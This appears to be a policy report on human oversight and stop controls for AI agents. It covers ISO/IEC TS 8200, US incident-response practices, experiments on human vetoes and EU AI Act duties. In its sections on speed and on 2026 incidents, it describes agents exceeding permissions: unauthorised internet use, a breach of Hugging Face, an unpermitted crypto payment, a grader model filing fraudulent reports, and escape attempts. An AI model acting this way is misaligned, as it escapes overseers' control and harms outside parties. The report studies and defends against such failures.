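All this is much easier if every payment carries a unique reference and the bank rejects a second payment with the same reference. The practice can then safely resend a payment whose outcome is unknown, but somebody has to build this in before the first payment.

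### Controllability in ISO/IEC TS 8200

ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published TS 8200 in April 2024. It is a voluntary technical specification, and applies to automated AI systems in general. Controllability, as ISO/IEC use the term, is the property that lets a controller intervene in how an AI system works. It has two conditions:

- The system can show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it.
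- The system can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

A stop button alone meets at most the second condition. If the manager can't see that the sixth payment is still in doubt, they don't know whether this is a good moment to stop.

TS 8200 also advises that each state should mean something to the business, last long enough to be tested, be visible to qualified people (for instance through logs), and be reachable through defined operations. A language model's internal workings are hard to describe this way, but the scaffolding can have clear states that let a person control the agent, such as "preparing", "waiting for approval", "paying" and "paused".

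An "out of control state" is an unsafe one in which the system can't listen for control instructions or can't carry them out. A lost connection is enough to cause this, even if the agent has done nothing wrong, so the practice should decide in advance what its agent does when it can't receive a stop signal. Pausing would be sensible for payments.

TS 8200 treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI work and an external one that controls it, the same separation that keeps a stop control outside the model. The external controller can be an authorised person or "another external agent", so a supplier could meet both conditions with software as the only controller. A buyer who wants a human veto has to ask for one separately. ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which seems right, since a person can't stop a system that doesn't accept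 instructions.

Much of the specification concerns transfers of control, in which one controller releases certain control points (the parts of the interface where someone can intervene) and another takes them over. If the manager takes over payments from the agent on Friday, each may assume the other is handling invoice seven, or both may pay it. ISO/IEC advise designers to reduce such uncertainty and to estimate the cost of each intervention, including its side effects.

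TS 8200 has further clauses on requirements, levels of controllability and testing. ISO sells the document for 159 Swiss francs, as ISO/IEC list it.

### The ten US practices

The October 2026 practices by NIST, NSA and CISA cover the whole course of an incident:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
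| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying the government; 10. Sharing information publicly |

For NIST, NSA and CISA, a control incident involves significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's explicit or implicit limits. A near-miss is an occurrence that didn't become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

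If the invoices agent disabled its own payment limit, that would be a control incident. If the software blocked the attempt, it would probably be a near-miss. The misread account number is likely neither, because the agent was doing its assigned job, though badly. The manager still needs to stop the agent, so a company shouldn't reserve its stop procedure for events that meet the official definition.

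The agencies have also described control incidents inconsistently. In a press release, NSA (2026) describes them as significant actions that have real-world impacts and fall outside the user's intent, which would include the misread account number. But the practices themselves include incidents that affect no external party, and their definition depends on the operator's controls rather than the user's intent. A company that writes its own reporting rules should use the definition in the practices because it is more precise.

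The practice on technical controls includes means of rapid termination, for near-misses as well as incidents. Operators should also write a control policy that sets out responses to particular scenarios, and use software to enforce it. For example, a policy could state that any attempt to change a payment limit ends the session, so that nobody has to decide at 3 am. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance also calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. An executive can't react within seconds, so it makes sense to let software or the person on duty stop a single run, and to leave the restart to someone senior.

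Drills and simulations should cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. At NIST's workshop in May, In-Q-Tel (2026), a technology investor for the US intelligence agencies, presented a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Such an exercise can reveal that nobody knows who may revoke a credential, but it doesn't test whether the stop button works. To test the button, the dental practice could give its agent a harmless job in a test account, press stop without warning, and record how long the agent takes to stop and what it leaves unfinished.

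The recovery practice is to verify and strengthen containment. This involves checking that the agent's activity has ended and that the controls work, and changing the conditions under which the agent restarts so that it doesn't fail in the same way again. A company should at least confirm that the old credentials no longer work, that no scheduled job is waiting to run, and that it has fixed the cause. It should then repeat the stop test. The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems try to defeat control measures before an operator relies on them, but they limit AI testing to cases where it couldn't harm critical systems.

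Hale (2026) writes that the practices in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* are aimed especially at models that are not yet on the market or have reduced safeguards, but NSA urges every organisation that uses AI to adopt them. That is ambitious for a small business, although the advice on limiting access and rehearsing a shutdown applies to any kind of agent. In a November bulletin, NIST listed among the areas for future work updating its general guide to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. This work may eventually be more useful to ordinary businesses.

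### Speed, sub-agents and effects outside the company

An agent can do a lot of damage before anyone reacts. If it makes five changes a second and a person needs 40 seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and press stop, the agent will make 200 more changes first. Limiting it to one change a second reduces this to 40. Holding every outgoing email for ten minutes is better still, because the person can cancel any that haven't been sent. *The AI agent kill switch problem* (Livingston, 2026) states that 41% of organisations report a security incident caused by an AI agent, and describes a gap between fast attacks and access controls.

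Software can react faster than a person. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that leading AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because there was so much data to examine. Johnson also reports that the three agencies caution against relying on AI alone for this. A fixed rule, such as a stop after ten payments in a minute, is easier to test than a second model, but it only catches problems that somebody foresaw. Both controls depend on detection, and Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

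Sub-agents may keep running after the main agent has stopped, so the scaffolding should keep a list of every sub-agent it has started and send the stop signal to all of them. It is safer still to give each sub-agent permissions that expire after a few minutes unless the scaffolding renews them. The sub-agent then loses its access when the renewals end, even if the stop signal never arrives. This works only on systems the company controls. If the company has passed a job to another company's agent, it can cancel the credentials it gave out, but it has to ask the other company to stop the agent.

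*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator's control, US authorities could not cut its electricity both quickly and lawfully. They would first have to find the hardware, and backup power could keep it running, as it did for data centres in two recent events when the grid connection failed. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. The paper also criticises current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

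No stop mechanism can undo an agent's action once a supplier has read the email, a stranger has withdrawn the €4,800, or another company has copied the patient records. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the US practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies ask operators to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But both measures are voluntary, and a reporting channel is useful only to a victim who has traced the agent to its operator. Protection against irreversible actions therefore has to come mainly from approval beforehand or a delay before they take effect.

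## How well human vetoes work

A veto prevents harm only if the person who holds it notices a bad action and refuses it in time. Researchers have tested for years whether people catch the mistakes of AI that only gives advice, and they have recently begun to test people who supervise agents. The results are mostly discouraging, but they vary a lot with what the person sees and how often the AI is wrong.

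### Experiments with AI that gives advice

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. Part of the reason is that people both accept wrong output and overrule correct output, as In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains. But average accuracy is an imperfect measure of a veto, because a reviewer who wrongly delays ten orders and stops one disastrous payment is worth having despite lowering the average.

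Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of errors, so it doesn't show how often the AI misled them across all the scans.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from a generic AI that discriminated. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI it came from. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the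 Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

A recruiter who sees an AI's recommendations one at a time can't tell whether it favours men, because the pattern appears only across many decisions. Having a person approve each case is therefore a poor way to prevent discrimination, and a monthly comparison of acceptance rates would probably reveal more.

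### Experiments with agents

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of approval steps by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. In the test, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

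Adding these reviewers to the automated check would have made almost no difference. They refused only six commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The comparison with auto mode is incomplete because a check that blocked every command would also score 100%, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for safe commands that auto mode blocked. The low human score is still hard to dismiss, since the commands were clearly dangerous.

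Better requests help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. For example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file that it built from the raw invoices. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

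| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the bad requests and took about twice as long as they did with the short description.

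*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of these overreaching actions. People who decided only on the actions that an automated reviewer passed to them blocked 54%, and people who wrote their own rules beforehand blocked 40%.

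The rules did badly because participants set 81% of them to "ask" and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Participants who set rules may have assumed that the rules had already removed the worst requests. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan assigned later recruits only to the rules group. Some of the excessive actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of those who decided on every action allowed. All three groups felt similarly in control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that a veto works.

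Reviewing finished work is also difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two, and contained a hidden error in the other two. The code with hidden errors passed the available checks, but participants knew that these covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors (39%). When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

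Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

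*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, the agent and its user worked out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. A redesigned display in the last study helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People often defended a wrong answer by pointing out that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

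The experiments on agents become more consistent when compared by how often something was wrong:

| Experiment | How common the problem was | Share that people stopped or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 requests | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |
| Yan, people who decided on every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden errors | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
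| Anthropic | 1 request in a session | 14% |

People did worst in the experiment where the problem was rarest. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that rarity was the cause. But ordinary work probably resembles Anthropic's test more than the others, because most of what a useful agent proposes is harmless. The 50% catch rate in the earlier example of when a review is worthwhile is likely too optimistic for a reviewer in a long session.

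All of these tests took place in artificial conditions, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds in most experiments on oversight. A person who could lose their own files might be more careful than a test participant, but might also be busier.

### What users of a deployed agent do

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. This figure alone doesn't show whether they read the requests, since most of the commands are probably safe. The experiment with dangerous commands is more informative because the right answer was always to refuse.

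The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a technical command, and users have opinions about how their project should develop. They may therefore reject a plan because they changed their minds rather than because it was dangerous, but the rejections do suggest that people read plans.

Many users also remove approval steps. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar requests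 and skipping reviews under time pressure. Users can therefore keep approving requests because they are tired of checking them, rather than because they trust the agent.

Human vetoes work less well when requests for approval are uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't make clear how the action would affect the files. Some reports fell into both groups.

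### More automatic approval, more interruptions

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people use its agents. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions or more did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9% in the figures that jc-aiwiki reproduces.

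Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop reviewing each action and intervene when needed. If so, they supervise better, because they focus on actions that could cause harm instead of routine approvals. Someone who knows the agent's usual mistakes can ignore 50 harmless file edits, then watch closely when it touches a database and stop it if necessary.

But the same figures could come from users who supervise less. Suppose a developer turns off approvals, answers emails for 20 minutes, and returns to find that the agent has rewritten the wrong part of the program. The developer stops the agent, which raises the interruption rate. With approvals on, the developer might have refused the first wrong edit, and that refusal would not have counted as an interruption. Some increase in interruptions is therefore almost inevitable when users can no longer refuse actions beforehand.

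Suppose two developers each give an agent 100 jobs and interrupt nine of them. Each agent starts to do something harmful in four jobs. The first developer stops three of these before the harm occurs, while the second stops all four only after it occurs. Both have an interruption rate of 9%, but only the first has an effective veto. To tell them apart, Anthropic would also need to record what the agent had already done when the user pressed stop, and whether anyone could undo it.

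Other explanations are possible too. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who dislike the agent may stop using it before they become experienced. Claude Code at the time asked about every action by default, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as copied by The Greek Courier, notes that part of the shift may therefore be users changing a setting to suit themselves. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans, so later increases in automatic approval will be even weaker evidence of what users have decided.

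Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### The workload of a reviewer

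Suppose an office's agents send one employee 400 approval requests a day, and each takes 30 seconds to read and answer:

400 × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 200 minutes = 3 hours 20 minutes

Reviewing 400 requests at thirty seconds each takes 3 hours 20 minutes, over 40% of an eight-hour day, not counting the time it takes to return to other work after each request. Thirty seconds is realistic. At the median times Hossain and colleagues measured, the same 400 requests would take about 1 hour 49 minutes with the short description and 3 hours 41 minutes with the best screen. An employer who allows one hour leaves nine seconds per request, less than people needed even for the short description.

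Human review can take many hours for each harmful action it stops. Suppose a reviewer spends 3 hours 20 minutes a day on 400 requests, of which 1% are harmful. If the reviewer catches 5% of the harmful ones, the rate in Anthropic's test after 50 or more requests, they stop one every five days on average, which takes 16 hours 40 minutes of paid reviewing. If the office could reduce the requests to 40 a day without losing the harmful ones, the reviewer could spend five minutes on each in the same total time.

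### When people noticed the incidents of 2026

The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 add evidence about timing. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during security tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) together give this sequence:

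| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes the tests |
| 11 July | Agents gain access to Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
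| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but judged that the alert they had received didn't justify it. The team that saw the first signs in May also had information that the leaders of the July response lacked. A faster stop button would have solved neither problem, but an automatic stop after any unauthorised internet access might have helped.

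In other cases, nobody could veto the agent's action because nobody knew about it. By mid-October, OpenAI had listed 19 incidents. Most had occurred in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, a model made a payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, and OpenAI did not find out until September. The model had questioned in its written reasoning whether it had permission, but no person read this warning in time to prevent the payment.

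The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that two outside researchers found 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a German wiki. OpenAI already knew about the incident, which happened in May, but had not disclosed it.

Intervention has also worked. TheZvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that it noticed problems with another model because it had limited and monitored the model's use. OpenAI said it then paused access, strengthened the safeguards and restored access. The International Bar Association reports that Anthropic, after its own incidents, paused training in late July and built a tool that automatically blocks attempts to escape a test environment.

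These cases show that even specialists with monitoring tools can take weeks to recognise a problem, so a dental practice that checks its agent's log once a month is unlikely to do better. The cases can't be used to estimate how often vetoes fail, because a company is more likely to publish an incident than a case where someone refused a harmful action, and several of the incidents involved models with reduced safeguards.

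### Ben Green's critique

If people often fail to catch an AI system's mistakes, a rule that requires human oversight may do more than fall short. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that it can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies on algorithms that governments use in making decisions. The argument has three steps:

1. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that they can't.
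2. The promise of oversight nevertheless makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. An agency can answer its critics by saying that a person always makes the final decision, and so avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all.
3. When the algorithm causes harm, the blame shifts to the person who reviewed its output, and away from the company that built it and the agency that chose it.

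Suppose a supplier knows that its AI agent sometimes cancels the wrong patients' appointments, and it adds an approval step instead of fixing the fault. A receptionist who gets 400 requests a day approves a wrong cancellation, and a patient misses urgent treatment. The supplier can blame the receptionist because the log shows that they clicked yes, although nobody could have checked 400 requests properly alongside the rest of the job.

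Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it, provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and give the public a chance to review and reject the case.

Human oversight sometimes works, so the first step of Green's argument is too sweeping if it means that oversight never does. People have taken over from self-driving cars in dangerous situations, and child welfare experts have corrected an algorithm's bad advice (*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, The Parliament Magazine). Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues readily identified errors that caused a visible failure. A reviewer who stops only 14% of dangerous commands is still better than no safeguard, if everything else stays the same.

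The disagreement is about whether other safeguards stay the same when a human approval step is added. If the step comes on top of spending limits, narrow permissions and a well-tested agent, it can only reduce harmful actions. If the supplier or the buyer relaxes those protections because "a person checks everything", the total risk can rise. Green's critique is strongest where the people harmed had no say in the choice of system, such as patients or applicants for benefits, and weaker where a business chooses its own agent and bears the losses.

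### Training, fewer requests and tests

Giving up human oversight of agents altogether would be hard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise an agent while it works, because testing beforehand can't cover everything it might do and reviewing only its outputs misses errors. One reply to Green is therefore to prepare reviewers better, and a study by Dissanayake and colleagues provides some support for this. Participants fixed 28% of hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, although practice may explain part of the gain. Knowledge of the work also seems to help reviewers more than experience with AI agents, which made no measurable difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%.

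Training doesn't always help. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Another reply is to ask reviewers less often, for example by batching requests or screening them automatically. The decline during long sessions in Anthropic's test supports this. But in Yan's experiment, the group with its own rules received about 11 requests instead of 18 and approved more of the bad ones. Fewer requests give people time to think, but they may not use it, particularly if they believe something else has already checked the action. Automated screens also need supervision. Forlini reports that in October an OpenAI model assigned to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

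The most direct reply to Green's critique is to test whether the reviewer catches mistakes. In a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it. This accepts much of what Green says. An institution could still use a human veto, but it would need evidence that the veto works before counting it as protection.

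### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether an organisation meets a legal duty of human oversight, such as the one in the EU AI Act.

An auditor using a checklist confirms that certain things are in place, such as training for the overseer, awareness of automation bias, and a stop button. This takes little effort and can reveal serious gaps like a missing stop button, but it can't establish that oversight works. The approval step in Anthropic's experiment would have satisfied a checklist because it appeared before the command ran and let the tester refuse, yet over 86% of the testers approved the dangerous command.

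In an experiment, the people who will do the job supervise the system for a set time while testers record whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and correctly override bad decisions. An organisation can also compare several designs, as Hossain and colleagues did with their four screens. Experiments measure performance directly, but only for those people, that system and the errors the testers thought of. Langer and colleagues point out that experiments need expertise and money, that the results may not carry over to another setting, and that it is unclear how often to repeat the tests when staff or software change. Testers also can't easily score a reviewer when experts disagree on the right answer, such as whether a hiring decision was fair.

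A test also needs many planted errors to measure the catch rate precisely. Suppose the office with 400 requests a day plants 20 harmful ones, made safe to approve, and the reviewer catches 15. The measured rate is 75%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. If the planted requests make up 1% of the total, the test takes 2,000 requests, or five working days. Planting them more densely would shorten the test, but would probably overstate how well the reviewer does in normal work, where harmful requests are rare.

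Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. Deciding by what is at stake would be better, because a checklist can give a clear result and still miss a reviewer who approves everything. For an agent that orders gloves, a checklist and a few planted mistakes are probably enough. An agent that can cancel urgent treatment justifies a proper experiment before anyone relies on the veto, and another when the workload or the approval screen changes substantially.

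Small businesses can't be expected to employ psychologists to test how well their human vetoes work. The provider could test the approval screen once with typical users and publish the results. Each deployer would then only need to test its own staff and workload. Clear standards would help both providers and deployers. Langer and colleagues warn that without such standards, businesses can't be sure they comply with the law, and almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

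## What EU law and its draft standard on human oversight require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is probably the best-known legal duty of human oversight. It covers only high-risk AI systems, and no provider has to meet it before December 2027. Until then, the EU rules that matter most for agents concern personal data and the large models that agents run on.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, so an agent isn't high-risk just because it works alone. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two routes into the high-risk category.

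An agent is high-risk if it is a product that EU law requires to have an independent safety assessment, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit and public benefits), law enforcement, migration, courts and elections.

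A recruitment agent that ranks applicants is therefore high-risk, unlike an agent that orders gloves. The dental practice's appointments agent is harder to classify. Annex III includes the triage of emergency patients, and an agent that decides whether a swollen jaw can wait until Monday is doing something close to that.

The intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This is a problem for general-purpose agents, which can do almost any office job. Under the draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's own examples promote them, as when the terms forbid recruitment but a promotional video shows the agent shortlisting applicants.

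The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and another firm, Hogan Lovells, calls it a very significant expansion that could affect both providers and deployers of agents. The rule stops suppliers from avoiding the law with small print. But read literally, it would also make a dental practice the deployer of a high-risk system even if it used the supplier's agent only to order gloves, which seems disproportionate to the risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the Commission accepted comments until 23 July 2026 and plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

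A supplier can't avoid the category by dividing the work among several agents. The law firm Freshfields explains that if one agent collects applications, a second scores them and a third writes the rejections, the draft guidelines treat all three as one system.

Adding an approval step doesn't remove high-risk status either. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, notes that human involvement can't change a system's intended purpose or area of use. However, human involvement can help a provider claim an exemption for Annex III systems that do only minor or preparatory work, such as sorting applications by date. The provider must document why the exemption applies, and it doesn't cover systems that profile people.

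A business can also become a provider without developing anything. Suppose the dental practice buys a general office agent whose supplier has clearly excluded recruitment. If the practice sets the agent up to rank applicants for a receptionist's job, it changes the intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14. If the supplier clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system, it doesn't have to help the practice comply.

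### New dates for high-risk systems

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems with a use listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

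Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting Article 14. Agents change often, so many will probably lose this exemption quickly. However, providers and authorities may well disagree about whether a new underlying model is a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

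The amending regulation also narrows the product route. A system that a manufacturer uses only for convenience, automation or better performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Commission must add the requirements for AI in machinery, which includes many robots, to the EU's separate machinery law by 2 August 2028.

### The five abilities in Article 14

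Article 14, *Human Oversight*, places duties mainly on providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The provider must also enable the people who oversee the system to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". One example of such a system is a recruitment agent that ranks applicants and emails rejections.

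The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for faults. A recruiter needs to know, for example, that the agent often misreads foreign qualifications. The recruiter also needs to see the agent's work in progress, since a finished shortlist won't show that the agent skipped 30 applications because it couldn't open the files.

The overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five duties because it requires only awareness. A provider might try to meet it with an on-screen warning, but people in the experiments on vetoes often approved bad actions even when they had good information. A provider that did nothing else could fail to comply with Article 14, because the system as a whole must still allow effective oversight.

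The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. If the agent gives an applicant 72 points, the recruiter has to know what the points measure and whether the difference between 72 and 75 is meaningful. Many of an agent's outputs are actions, such as rejecting an applicant, so the recruiter also needs to see what led to the rejection before judging it.

The fourth ability, which comes closest to a veto, is to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 14 doesn't specify when the person must be able to do this, but a recruiter, for example, can't disregard a rejection that has already reached the applicant. For irreversible actions, a provider would therefore usually need an approval step or a veto window to make this ability useful.

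Last, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Ending the program may not be enough, because it can leave actions such as payments half-finished.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve an action beforehand. A provider can comply by putting a human on the loop, if that suits the risk. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

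The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" allows one article to cover both an exam-marking program and a system that helps run a power station. It also makes compliance hard to judge. Article 14 sets no minimum share of harmful actions that a reviewer must stop, so a provider can't know from the text alone whether stopping 60% is enough.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, lists four that relate to oversight: following the provider's instructions, carrying out the oversight measures, checking that the input data suit the purpose, and suspending use if a risk or malfunction appears. The deployer is responsible for input data only to the extent that it controls them.

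The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A junior recruiter who is not allowed to overrule the ranking has no veto, even if the software has an override button. A company that gives one employee an hour a day to answer 400 requests has arguably failed to provide the necessary support, but Article 26 sets no limit on workload.

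Other duties make it easier to discover and challenge mistakes. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people, so a rejected applicant should at least know that an agent was involved. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

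Breaking these duties can lead to a fine. For large companies, the limit is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses, it is whichever is lower.

### Agents that are not high-risk

Agents for shopping, scheduling and most office work will generally fall outside the high-risk category if their providers market them carefully. Articles 14 and 26 then don't apply, so the AI Act doesn't require the dental practice to approve its agent's glove orders or have a stop button.

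According to the law firm Steptoe, the delay does not affect the Act's existing bans on certain AI practices, its duties on providers of general-purpose models, or most of its transparency duties, which began on 2 August 2026. Under the transparency rules, an agent that chats with patients must make clear that it is an AI system, unless this is obvious.

Providers and deployers of any AI system must also take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use it. Before the July amendments weakened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could. The dental practice could reasonably start with a short course on how the agent works and where it fails, and it doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular standard.

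Which authority supervises an agent depends partly on who developed its underlying model. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises most agents whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the model. Many agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic fit this description. National authorities supervise most other agents. They also supervise businesses that use an agent from one of these companies.

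The amending regulation also includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the technologies that an independent assessment body is competent to check. These codes don't make agents high-risk or create duties for people who use them.

### The draft standard on human oversight

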